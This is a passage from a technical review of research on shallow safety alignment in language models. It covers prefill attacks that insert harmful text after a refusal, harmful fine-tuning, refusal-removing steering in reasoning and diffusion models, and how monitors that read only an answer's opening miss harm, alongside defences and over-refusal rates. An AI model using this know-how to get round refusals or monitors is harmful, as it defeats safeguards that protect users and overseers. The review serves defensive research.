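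3. The gradient is the direction and size of the change that training makes to the weights. A late token in a refusal contributes less than C·√(2ε)/(1 − ε) to it, so the early tokens dominate. A similar limit holds for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.
4. By step 2, an update driven by the early tokens also barely moves the late predictions. The model stays nearly as confident about them, so the argument applies again to the next update.

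After training, the model's predictions for later tokens therefore remain close to the base model's. This includes its predictions partway through a harmful answer, which is where the model starts when given a prefill.

Ordinary supervised training shows the effect. The push on the correct token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 5 per cent, the push is 0.95, while a later word with a probability of 99 per cent gets a push of only 0.01.

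Real models are much less certain than the proof assumes. At the measured probability of about 0.5, ε is also about 0.5 and the limit in step 1 is about 1. The sensitivity can never exceed 0.5, so the limit is informative only when the next token has a probability above 0.875. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements support only a "soft" version of the assumption.

In that softer version, a late token still receives a push of about 0.5, and a refusal has many late tokens. Much of this push may only teach the model to favor one wording of a refusal over another. The average may also combine many near-certain tokens with a few uncertain ones, in which case the proof would describe the near-certain ones well. Either possibility could make the explanation hold, but the proof doesn't show that either is true.

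The theorem also requires that training change the weights only slightly overall. Lyu and colleagues assume that such a change is enough to make the model open with a refusal. The theorem therefore explains why the late predictions would stay the same, but not why the early ones would change.

### Rival explanations

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues explain shallow alignment differently in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They attribute it to a token's position, and argue that training begins to change the whole answer but leaves the change incomplete. In their view, late tokens produce weaker gradients because their predictions depend on a longer context, while early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that affect them receive gradients from many parts of the answer.

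Lyu and colleagues argue for these mechanisms without proving them. The first is doubtful because, in a transformer, the loss at each token reaches the weights through the same number of layers, whatever the token's position. Recovery training is also evidence that position isn't the main cause, since a few hundred examples taught a model to refuse even when it was well into a harmful answer. This success follows from Lyu and colleagues' account, because a refusal is very surprising after harmful text and so produces a large gradient even at a late position.

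To find where learning was incomplete, Bach and colleagues counted "base-favoured" tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. On harmful requests with a harmful opening, they counted about 45 such tokens at each of the first few positions and about 35 at later ones. On harmless requests, they counted about 30 at the early positions and about 25 at later ones. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

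These counts are hard to interpret. A token that safety training has suppressed is also base-favoured, so the counts can reflect successful training. The researchers also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the change of release.

The practical results are stronger than the explanation, and they indicate that late predictions can be improved whichever explanation is right. At every step, Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, in proportion to the difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the attack success rate after a four-token harmful opening from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 68.0 to 66.8. This requires running the base model alongside the chat model, so they also trained models that do not need it. Against longer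 openings, the training reduced attack success from 90.1 to 14.8 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 85.9 to 44.3 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it did about as well as the recovery training of Qi and colleagues (0.5 against 0.8 per cent).

A third explanation concerns what training rewards. In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) proves that the gradient concentrates on the positions where harm is decided and vanishes beyond them. The proof divides the harmfulness of an answer among its tokens. For example, if an answer has a 50 per cent chance of ending harmfully before its first word and a 1 per cent chance once that word is "Sorry", the first word removes 49 percentage points of risk and leaves only one for the rest of the answer to remove. If an answer is already harmful and the grader judges it as a whole, stopping halfway cannot improve the grade, so this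 kind of training gives the model no reason to learn to recover.

The training data may add to the problem. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, a separate project from the work on shallow safety alignment, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that the difference between preferred and rejected answers often lies in their early tokens.

These explanations can all be partly true, and most of them suggest that developers need to show the model examples where, at many points in an answer, the outcome is still open or the right continuation is surprising.

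### When harm enters a refusal

Lyu and colleagues tested whether a refusal already under way keeps the rest of the response safe. They inserted a short harmful passage after part of a refusal and let the model continue. In Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma 2 9B, the attack success rate was above 75 per cent and generally rose with the length of the passage. Even ten harmful tokens could redirect a refusal that was already many tokens long.

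They then gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of further training. The first used complete refusals. The second used a version of recovery training in which the answer began with 50 tokens of harmful text. The third placed the same amount of harmful text inside a refusal. For each example in the third kind, they tried 32 positions, chose the one from which the current model most favoured harmful text over a renewed refusal, and trained the model to refuse from that point. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

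| Further training | Inside a refusal, 25 | Inside a refusal, 100 | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete refusals | 76.6 | 85.8 | 75.3 | 84.3 |
| Recovery from the start | 18.4 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 20.9 |
| Recovery from inside a refusal | 2.7 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 21.2 |

The first row is the most relevant to first-token interventions. With ordinary training, harmful text was about as effective after a partial refusal as at the start of the answer, which suggests that the model continues in the direction of the most recent text.

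Training a model to recover from harmful text in one part of a response only partly helped it recover in another. Training on harmful openings left the model much more vulnerable to harmful text inside a refusal. Training inside refusals closed most of that gap but did no better against long harmful openings. In Gemma 2 9B it did worse: after 100 harmful tokens at the start, the attack success rate was 29.2 per cent, compared with 22.6 per cent for training on harmful openings.

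Training inside refusals also reduced the success rate of prompts tuned by an optimisation program from 34.5 to 2.5 per cent. That test compared the trained model only with the original one, so the gain may come from recovery training in general. The tests used only harmful requests, so they did not measure whether the trained models refuse harmless requests more often.

The scoring is also a weakness. Each continuation ran for only 50 tokens and counted as harmful if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. A continuation that apologised again and then resumed the harmful answer would have counted as safe, although this is the kind of failure under study, and an aimless but harmless one would have counted as harmful.

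The result shows that a model can still produce harmful text after it refuses. It does not show how often models do this by themselves, because the researchers inserted harmful text into the answer. Ordinary users of a chat service usually cannot do that, so the result matters most where an attacker can control part of the answer or where the model itself produces a harmful phrase.

### Refusals that turn harmful by themselves

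Models can also abandon a refusal without any supplied text, at least after harmful training. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding model, on 300 harmful programming requests paired with compliant answers. They then gave it 110 harmful requests and grouped these by the probability the model initially assigned to refusing.

| Initial probability of refusal | Requests | Began with a refusal, then turned harmful |
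|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

In all, 83 of the 110 answers began as refusals and became harmful. The lowest band contains too few requests for a reliable rate, but the other two are large enough to show that a confident refusal opening did not stop this model from going on to give harmful answers. A monitor that checked only the opening would have passed most of the harmful answers.

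However, the model had been rewarded in training for writing harmful answers, and it evidently still tended to open with a refusal but could no longer finish one. Before this training, it complied with only 8 per cent of a related set of 198 requests. The figures in the table therefore do not show how often a model without such training abandons its refusals. They are relevant to companies that let customers fine-tune models on their own data, and to anyone who uses an open model that someone else has modified.

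Harmful training can also remove the refusal opening. When Tian and colleagues instead trained the same model on a general set of harmful requests, the average probability that it would open with a refusal fell from 0.86 to 0.05 on another group of test requests. A first-token intervention might restore the refusal opening in such a model, but the first experiment gives little reason to expect that the rest of the answer would be safe.

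An intervention that secures only "I" or "Sorry" may stop acting before the response is committed to a refusal. Tian and colleagues show a refusal from Llama 3.1 8B that begins with the tokens "I", "can" and "'t". The first two could also begin an offer of help, so only the third makes the response a refusal. A Mistral model fine-tuned with a different defence repeatedly wrote "I'm sorry, but I can assist with that" in response to programming tasks.

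Harmful fine-tuning also weakened models' refusals more than their ability to recognise harm. Tian and colleagues trained linear probes at the last prompt token of three models before and after such fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models complied with 97 to 98 per cent of harmful requests, yet probes on their later layers still had more than a 97 per cent chance of scoring a random harmful request above a random harmless one. They trained new probes for each version, so a probe trained before fine-tuning might not have worked afterwards.

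### Training on the whole refusal

The defence that Tian and colleagues propose, SafeHold, works during fine-tuning and adds nothing when the model runs. The company offering the service chooses eight harmful requests and one standard refusal. At each update, it minimises

loss on the customer's data + 0.6 × (change in the first-token probabilities) + 1.0 × (loss on the complete refusal)

The second term penalises any change from the original model's probabilities for the first answer token on the eight requests. The third trains the model to predict every token of the standard refusal. By removing or shortening these terms, the researchers could compare training on the opening with training on the whole refusal. The table gives the average attack success rate across five models and three sets of harmful programming requests.

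| Safety terms during harmful fine-tuning | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 95.1 |
| First-token probabilities held in place | 71.9 |
| First-token probabilities and first refusal token | 61.7 |
| Complete refusal only | 43.3 |
| First-token probabilities and complete refusal | 23.1 |

Extending the training from the first refusal token to the whole refusal lowered the attack success rate from 61.7 to 23.1 per cent. The whole-refusal version did better in all 15 combinations of model and test set. It also had lower average over-refusal, at 2.7 per cent against 4.9 for the first-token version. It was safer than the original models, which complied with 52.0 per cent of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning.

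The size of the gain is uncertain because the comparison used one training run per setting and some results were erratic. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, adding the first refusal token to the second term raised attack success from 28.5 to 79.2 per cent. In a DeepSeek model, attack success rose from 34.8 to 69.7 per cent when the weight on the complete refusal was halved, and to 59.2 per cent when it was doubled. The chosen weight was also the one that did best on these same test sets.

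The result seems to conflict with an earlier study, in which Qi and colleagues preserved most refusals through harmful fine-tuning by protecting mainly the first five tokens. The two studies used different models, data and methods, but the number of protected tokens may explain part of the difference. Five tokens are often enough to reach the "not" in "I cannot", but one token almost never is. Both results would then fit the view that a refusal becomes stable only after the model has written the words that commit it to refusing.

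### How short tests can mislead

Even a small chance of turning harmful at each token can add up over a long answer. If the chance is h at every token, the share of answers that have turned after n tokens is

1 − (1 − h)^n

The next table uses invented rates for illustration. Safeguard A acts only on the first token and leaves a 0.05 per cent chance of failure at each later token. Safeguard B acts on every token and reduces that chance to 0.005 per cent.

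| Tokens after the opening | Turned harmful, A | Turned harmful, B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| 512 | 22.6% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 39.4% | 4.9% |

After 50 tokens, the safeguards differ by about two percentage points, which a small test could easily miss. In a test of 100 such answers, there is an 8 per cent chance that safeguard A would show no failures. After 1,000 tokens, the difference is about 34 points. Real tests have used shorter lengths than this. Lyu and colleagues let models write 50 more tokens, Howard and colleagues stopped at 128, and Zhu and Zhu stopped their safety responses at 512. If real failures built up in this way, all of these tests would overstate how much a first-token intervention achieves in long answers.

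In practice, the chance of a response turning harmful is unlikely to stay constant from token to token. Autoregressive consistency should make a refusal more stable as it grows, and many refusals end after a sentence or two, so they have no later tokens that could turn harmful. If the chance began higher but halved every 50 tokens, 2.5 per cent of answers could still turn harmful within the first 50 tokens, but only 4.9 per cent would ever do so.

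Requests also differ. If 2.5 per cent of them led to failure almost at once and the rest never did, the result after 50 tokens would be the same as for safeguard A, and it would still be 2.5 per cent after 1,000. The risk of failure could also rise at particular points, such as when a model finishes refusing and begins to suggest alternatives, or when it quotes the request. A 50-token test cannot distinguish between these cases. Researchers would need to let answers finish and record where any harm begins.

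The danger is greater for safe answers that are not refusals. A model may respond to a harmful request with several hundred tokens of general information, and it could become specific in any new paragraph. Zhu and Zhu's judge counts such replies as safe, so their results may include answers with many more chances to turn harmful than a short apology has.

### Stored states or written words

How long the effect of a first-token intervention lasts also depends on how it reaches later tokens. The words of a refusal can produce much of the effect on their own. Qi and colleagues gave base models a refusal opening without directly altering any hidden states, and the models mostly went on refusing. Zhu and Zhu's formatting results are harder to explain this way, because pages of mathematical working separate the intervention from the final line. The stored keys and values may have carried the effect,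 or the opening words may have committed the model to a format.

Other experiments show that stored states can carry behaviour. When *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) replaced a model's stored keys and values with those of a differently trained version, conventions and dispositions from fine-tuning transferred with them. But this is a much larger change than a first-token intervention, because it replaces the stored states of the content itself.

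Smaller changes may have weaker effects. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) compared two ways of influencing a model's coding style: editing the stored values and writing the same guidance in the prompt. The edits had a little over half the effect of the written guidance (1.93 to 2.47 on the test's scale, against 3.67 to 3.80). The comparison covered only 15 coding tasks.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered refusal in three models at every token and froze parts of the attention calculation as they were without steering. Freezing the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on other tokens, reduced the effect of steering by 8.8 per cent on average. Freezing the value vectors, which carry the information being drawn on, reduced it by 64 per cent. Steering refusal therefore works mainly by changing the information that tokens pass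 on.

Attention helps to explain why one-token steering needs more strength than full steering. When every token carries the same added value, an attention head's output includes all of that value, however the head divides its attention, but if only one token carries it, the output includes only a share equal to the head's attention to that token.

However, the finding about attention weights may not apply to one-token steering. Adding the same vector to every token shifts all the keys by roughly the same amount, and this shift largely cancels out when the model compares them. Changing only one token, which Cheng and colleagues did not test, could raise or lower the attention that token receives.

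Researchers could test this directly for refusals by steering the opening, letting the model write part of an answer, and then recomputing the stored states from the words alone. If the model still refused as reliably as before, the words would be producing the effect. If harmful answers became more common, the stored states would have been contributing to the refusals.

Lyu and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that the words of a safe opening, or the states stored with them, are enough to keep the rest of a response safe under attack. When harmful text followed part of a refusal, the model usually continued the harmful text, even though it could still attend to the refusal's words and stored states. To prevent this, an early intervention would have to affect later tokens more strongly than an ordinary refusal does.

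## What counts as the first token in reasoning and diffusion models

A reasoning model's output has two openings: the start of the reasoning and, often hundreds of tokens later, the start of the answer. A first-token intervention acts at the first opening, but the user mainly reads what follows the second. For a prompt x, reasoning t and answer y,

P(t, y | x) = P(t | x) × P(y | x, t)

A change at the start of the reasoning can affect the answer through the words of the reasoning or through the stored keys and values. In Zhu and Zhu's formatting test, the effect of an early change persisted after pages of mathematical working. Reasoning about a harmful request may instead counteract the change, because it may include arguments for and against refusing.

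### Where a reasoning model decides to refuse

A reasoning model's refusal could be determined before it starts to reason, while it reasons, or as it moves on to the answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four open models on 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, with five reasoning traces per prompt and five answers per trace. An automatic grader scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

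If the reasoning made no difference, the answers to a prompt would vary as much after one piece of reasoning as across all five. If instead one piece of reasoning always led to refusal and another always to compliance, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across the two and zero within each. In all four models, fixing the reasoning greatly reduced the variation for many prompts. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the answer was almost certain once the reasoning was complete.

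Many other prompts produced the same outcome every time. For these, the test cannot show whether the outcome was determined before the reasoning began or each piece of reasoning led to the same conclusion. Ri and colleagues' probes predicted refusal much better near the end of the prompt, which suggests that the outcome is determined before reasoning begins for at least some requests.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then chose 32 prompts per model for which the reasoning clearly determined the outcome. They cut the reasoning after each sentence and generated ten new continuations from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it was settled gradually during the reasoning.

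The first sentence could have a large effect on compliance. For one harmful request, the researchers took five opening sentences with nearly the same meaning and generated 15 continuations from each. They also tried the same sentences in a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives average compliance scores.

| Opening sentence | Llama-based model | Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
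| A | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| E | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All the sentences came from the Llama-based model, but they had broadly similar effects in the other one. DeepSeek made both models by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, and used the same larger model for both. They may have learned the same links between opening sentences and refusals from it, although the researchers did not test the larger model.

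These results support acting early, but they don't show that acting on the first token alone is enough. All five sentences began with the same word, so a monitor that read only that word could not have told them apart. The contrast with GPT-OSS-20B also limits how far the result applies. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train that model to reason about safety policies, whereas the distilled models learned by copying finished reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B is also larger, so training may not fully explain the contrast.

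### A drop at the first reasoning token

In *First Token Matters*, Yang and colleagues looked for the weak point inside distilled models by comparing three DeepSeek models with instruction-tuned models from the same families, which answer without reasoning first. In each instruction-tuned model, they switched off the attention heads that contributed most to refusal and recorded how the hidden states changed. They used these changes to get a refusal vector v for each layer. A token's refusal score is the average of h·v over all layers, where h is the token's hidden state at that layer.

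On harmful requests, the paired models had fairly similar scores while processing the prompt. At the first generated token, the instruction-tuned model's score stayed high and the reasoning model's score fell sharply. The researchers call this onset refusal collapse. They measure it by how much the gap between the two models widens:

relative change = (gap at first generated token − gap at last prompt token) / average size of the four scores

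For example, if the instruction-tuned model scores 10 at both positions and the reasoning model falls from 8 to 2, the gap grows by 6, from 2 to 8. The average size of the four scores is 7.5, so the relative change is 6/7.5, or 80 per cent. Over 100 harmful prompts, the relative change averaged 189 per cent for the 8B Llama-based model, 100 per cent for a 14B Qwen-based model and 20 per cent for the 7B Qwen-based model.

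The size of the drop is a poor measure of how unsafe a model is. The 7B model had by far the smallest drop, but it answered more harmful requests than the 8B model. The 8B model's score also dropped noticeably on harmless requests.

Part of the drop may reflect how reasoning begins. The distilled models nearly always opened with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse, while instruction-tuned models often open a refusal with "I'm sorry". Yang and colleagues examined the words that the deeper layers promoted and found that those layers suppressed refusal words whether the response ended in refusal or harm. A low score at the first token therefore cannot by itself explain why some responses recover.

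### Changing the first reasoning token

Interventions at that position are better evidence that it matters. Yang and colleagues forced the models to begin their reasoning with one to eight tokens of safety-related text. In a separate test, they added the refusal vectors only to the hidden states of the first generated token. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on StrongREJECT.

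| Change at the start of the reasoning | Qwen-based, 7B | Llama-based, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 37.4 |
| One token ("Safety") | 20.1 | 4.5 |
| Three tokens | 25.9 | 3.5 |
| Five tokens | 15.7 | 7.4 |
| Eight tokens | 24.6 | 10.5 |
| Refusal vectors added | 15.0 | 7.4 |

A single word prevented more than half of the harmful answers in one model and nearly nine-tenths in the other, and longer phrases were not reliably better. The experiments did not include a neutral word, so the benefit may come partly from replacing the usual opening, "Okay", with any other word.

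Adding the refusal vectors worked about as well as forcing a word. The vectors take effect one position too late to change the first word, so a model can apparently begin with its usual "Okay" and still be redirected.

Yang and colleagues then replaced the word with SafeToken, an artificial token made up of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. They trained these numbers on 1,000 examples and left the model's weights unchanged. SafeToken goes at the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning. The next table shows results without and with SafeToken, in per cent.

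| Measure | Qwen-based, 7B | Llama-based, 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, StrongREJECT | 49.2 → 4.8 | 37.3 → 2.2 | 5.8 → 0.0 |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 52.7 → 24.9 | 50.8 → 23.2 | 39.8 → 16.4 |
| Attack success, optimised prompts | 64.5 → 16.0 | 62.0 → 25.3 | 43.5 → 8.3 |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 13.2 → 37.2 | 5.2 → 11.6 | 1.6 → 11.2 |
| Accuracy, MMLU | 63.5 → 61.6 | 69.9 → 66.0 | 82.8 → 78.5 |
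| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 78.4 → 82.0 | 75.2 → 75.2 | 79.6 → 82.8 |

SafeToken stopped nearly all undisguised requests in StrongREJECT. It was much weaker against adversarial prompts and at least doubled over-refusal in every model. The researchers suggest that a jailbreak can stop the model from recognising a request as harmful, whereas SafeToken helps a model act on harm it has already recognised.

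STAR-1, which fine-tunes every weight on similar data, reduced attack success on WildJailbreak to 7.8 per cent in the Llama-based model, but its over-refusal rate was 25.2 per cent, more than twice SafeToken's.

The token's position mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained a token for the beginning of the prompt instead, attack success on StrongREJECT was 41.9 per cent in the Llama-based model and 64.9 per cent in the Qwen-based one, higher than with no token. They used the same training settings for both positions, and settings better suited to the beginning of the prompt might have narrowed the difference. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that any early signal is enough.

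### Recovery within a few steps

A safeguard can also act only when the reasoning shows signs of harm. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested this on six reasoning models that accept images in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*. Their method, SafeThink, uses a separate safety classifier to score each new reasoning step. If the score falls below a threshold, the software rejects the step, inserts a short reminder to think safely and has the model write the step again.

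The researchers switched this correction off after the first m steps and varied m. In three combinations of model and test, attack success fell steeply as m rose and was low by m = 3, often by m = 2. A step is a passage of reasoning containing many tokens, so three steps are much longer than the five tokens in Zhu and Zhu's longer prefix. The classifier also has to process each step before the software can determine whether to intervene.

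Averaged over the models, SafeThink reduced the attack success rate from 44.0 to 5.3 per cent, and accuracy on a visual mathematics test stayed at 63.5 per cent. It added between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds to responses that took about seven to nine seconds. Under the strict scoring, an attack counted as successful if any of three responses contained harmful content in either the reasoning or the answer. However, the researchers chose the wording of the reminder using examples from the same four sets of attacks used for testing, so the reminder may work less well against unfamiliar attacks.

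With the reminder, generating two candidates for the next step and keeping the safer one was enough to reach the threshold, whereas even 20 candidates were not enough without it. Under attack, the models evidently gave safe continuations almost no probability until the reminder changed the context.

Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early steps set the direction of the reasoning. Their experiment shows that the correction can stop after a few steps, but not that it has to start at the first. To test that, they would have needed to leave the first steps uncorrected and make the same number of corrections later.

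### The opening of the final answer

A model can reason towards a refusal and still not refuse. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to estimate a refusal score throughout the reasoning. In models with poor safety records, the score stayed comparable to that of well-aligned models for most of the reasoning, then dropped over the last few tokens before the answer. Phi and the reasoning version of Qwen3 showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short in the less safe models, the drop was smaller and refusals increased.

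This seems to conflict with *First Token Matters*, which places the failure at the start of the reasoning. The two projects measure refusal differently, one with vectors from an instruction-tuned model and the other with a trained probe, so a drop in one score may not appear in the other. Both drops occur where the model moves from one part of its output to the next, so a model could have a weakness at both points. In that case, intervening only on the first reasoning token might leave the second weakness in place.

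The reasoning between the two openings can also make a refusal harder to overturn by changing the hidden states. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this on the Llama-based DeepSeek model with 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. They measured a refusal direction at the template tokens and steered against it at every position. Steering overturned 39 per cent of the refusals when the model's original reasoning, which supported refusal, stayed in place, and 70 per cent when there was no reasoning.

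When the model wrote its reasoning under steering, it complied with 94 per cent of the requests. When the researchers kept that reasoning but removed the steering, it still complied with 48 per cent. The written reasoning alone therefore accounted for about half of the effect. The rest may have come from altered stored states or from steering the answer directly, because removing the steering ended both.

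These experiments weakened refusals, and the model might respond differently to attempts to strengthen them. If the result holds in both directions, a correction made after the model has written reasoning that favours compliance would have to overcome that reasoning, which is a reason to intervene earlier.

In 50 responses that Yang, Meier and colleagues had labelled by hand, searching for stock phrases identified only 36 per cent of the refusals, while a safety classifier identified 84 per cent. Tests that rely on phrase-matching may therefore greatly underestimate how often reasoning models refuse.

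### Moving the decision to a later token

Developers can also choose where in its output a model decides whether to comply. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, train a model to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. They accept that a few tokens can determine the rest of a response, and try to make the model consider the request before it writes them. The method is meant for attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, where no single message looks harmful.

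The training uses reinforcement learning. Each practice conversation comes from a request already labeled harmful or harmless. The model receives a reward of 1 if the decision in its last turn matches that label and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise, so no other model has to judge the reply.

The table compares unmodified models, models that were only instructed to use the format, and trained models. All figures are percentages. Higher is better for safe answers, and lower is better for refusals of harmless requests.

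| Model | Measure | Unmodified | Format only | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safe answers, average of five tests | 59.9 | 66.3 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safe answers, human-written attacks | 38.0 | 44.3 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals, XSTest | 10.0 | 8.0 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals, XSB | 30.0 | 33.8 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Safe answers, average of five tests | 46.1 | 71.8 | 93.4 |
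| Qwen3-8B | Safe answers, human-written attacks | 22.3 | 46.9 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Refusals, XSTest | 7.2 | 14.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Refusals, XSB | 15.6 | 37.9 | 56.8 |

Training made both models much safer, but they then refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB, a second over-refusal test. Ma, Liu and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. Scores on six tests of general ability barely changed, but the researchers ran those tests without the chat template, so the models did not write an assessment or decision. The scores are therefore little evidence of how much the format reduces general ability in use.

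Several experiments show that the decision affects the reply. Removing the decision from the format while keeping the assessment lowered safety on every test, and removing the assessment lowered it much less. Forcing the decision to be "refuse" made even the untrained models reply safely every time. Forcing it to be "comply" made the untrained models unsafe, but the trained ones mostly stayed safe, so training had changed more than the decision.

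With this format, the difference between the trained and untrained models was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply, whereas ordinary safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. In Qwen3-8B, which kept its ordinary reasoning on, the decisive token comes after both the reasoning and the assessment, possibly hundreds of tokens into the output.

A decision to refuse did not keep the whole reply safe. When the researchers inserted the opening of a harmful reply after a forced refusal, a handful of tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety, as autoregressive consistency would predict. The trained Llama model resisted short openings and weakened gradually as they grew longer, while the trained Qwen model soon did little better than its untrained version. Ma, Liu and colleagues exclude attackers who can insert text after the refusal from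 their threat model. The attacks also followed fixed scripts, so the results do not show how well the method would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

### Models with no first token in time

The diffusion language models discussed here are masked diffusion models, which begin with an answer made up entirely of blanks. At each step, the model predicts all the blanks at once, fills in some of them, and runs again on the partly completed text. Researchers call filling in a position "committing" it. The model can use text on both sides of a position to predict it, and the leftmost word need not be the first one committed.

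Diffusion models often divide the answer into blocks and complete one block before starting the next. In one common test setting, a 128-token answer has four blocks of 32 tokens, and the model takes 128 steps. "First" could therefore mean the leftmost position, the earliest step or the first block.

Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared several of these possibilities in LLaDA-8B. They removed a refusal direction from the model's hidden states, which made it stop refusing harmful requests, and then restricted the change to particular positions or steps. Changing only the prompt positions produced most of the effect, while changing only the answer positions produced little or none. Changing both produced the largest effect. Herbster and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ordinary models.

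However, "prompt-only" means something different in a diffusion model. LLaDA recalculates the prompt's hidden states at every step instead of storing them, so the researchers altered the same positions repeatedly while the model generated the answer. The result shows that the prompt is an effective place to intervene, but not that intervening once is enough.

In a separate test of timing, steering during the first few steps of each block had the largest effect. Steering during the last few steps had little effect until the window was long enough to include earlier ones. Limiting the early steering to the first block worked about as well as repeating it in every block. As in the reasoning experiments, steering was used to remove refusals. Shnaidman and colleagues did not test whether the same schedule could make a model refuse when it would otherwise comply.

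Once harmful content appears, it tends to stay. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) gave LLaDA harmful prompts and marked a newly committed token as risky if its hidden state's similarity to a harmful direction exceeded a threshold. In successful attacks, 80 per cent of risky tokens were still above the threshold 32 steps later, and 72 per cent were after 96 steps. In failed attacks, the figures were 64 and 60 per cent. Some persistence is expected because standard generation does not replace a committed token. The figures for failed attacks are more informative because they show that an answer can contain many lasting risky tokens and still be harmless.

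Lee and colleagues propose a defence that relies on a diffusion model's ability to turn committed words back into blanks. The defence steers the blank positions at every step, with a strength that depends on the current risk. After the first block, a small classifier checks the text. If it finds harm, the defence blanks out that block and 80 per cent of the prompt, and the model fills them in again under steering.

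On one set of harmful requests, this reduced the success of attacks that add a fixed adversarial prefix from 32.7 to 0.7 per cent in LLaDA-8B. Against an attack designed for diffusion models, which exploits their use of context on both sides of a token, success fell only from 85.5 to 63.4 per cent. It was 73.5 per cent without the steering and 84.0 without the check, so both contributed to the defence. In Dream-7B, another diffusion model, average attack success on the same requests barely changed, from 18.5 to 17.3 per cent.

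The classifier worked better when it checked early. In Dream-7B, the diffusion-specific attack succeeded 59.3 per cent of the time when the check came a quarter of the way through the answer and 76.0 per cent when it came at the end. Lee and colleagues therefore check only once, after the first block. Checking after every block in LLaDA-8B lowered attack success from 59.3 to 52.6 per cent with almost no change in over-refusal, but it raised the extra computation from 19.5 to 39.4 per cent. They consider the improvement too small to justify the added computation, though a developer might disagree because the attack still succeeds more than half the time.

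## What it costs to check every token

Developers of ordinary models face the same tradeoff between safety and computation as Lee and colleagues, since a monitor that reads a whole answer may have to score hundreds or thousands of tokens. Unlike steering, monitoring does not degrade the writing, but it takes computation, can delay the text, and may require engineering work to access the model's hidden states. The overhead depends less on how many tokens the monitor scores than on what kind of monitor it is.

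### Three ways to read an answer

| Monitor | Added computation | When the verdict is ready | What it needs to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A small calculation on hidden states the model has already computed | With each token | The running model's hidden states |
| Separate classifier, every token | A second model processes every token | Just after each token | The text |
| Separate classifier, sentence ends | A second model processes every token but gives fewer verdicts | After each sentence | The text |

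A separate classifier can store the keys and values of earlier tokens, as the main model does, so that it processes each token only once. If it starts afresh at every check, it has to reprocess all the earlier tokens each time. For a 160-token answer, checking every 10 tokens then means processing 10 + 20 + … + 160 = 1,360 tokens instead of 160, and checking at every token means processing 12,880. Checking only at sentence ends therefore saves much more computation for a classifier that starts afresh than for one that stores its earlier work.

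### The arithmetic of a probe

A linear probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads, so a probe on L layers with hidden states of d numbers takes 2Ld operations per token. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate this for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, assuming 46 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. They compare the probe with a small separate classifier of four billion parameters, which needs about two operations per parameter for each token.

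probe: 2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token

separate classifier: 2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations per token

The classifier needs about 21,000 times as many operations as the probe. If Gemma had twice the assumed number of layers and twice the assumed width, the ratio would still be above 5,000. At two operations per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter model itself needs about 54 billion operations per token. The separate classifier would add about 15 per cent to that, and the probe less than a thousandth of 1 per cent.

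Limiting a probe to the first token would therefore save almost no computation. A developer might still want to probe only the opening for another reason, such as avoiding false alarms later in the answer.

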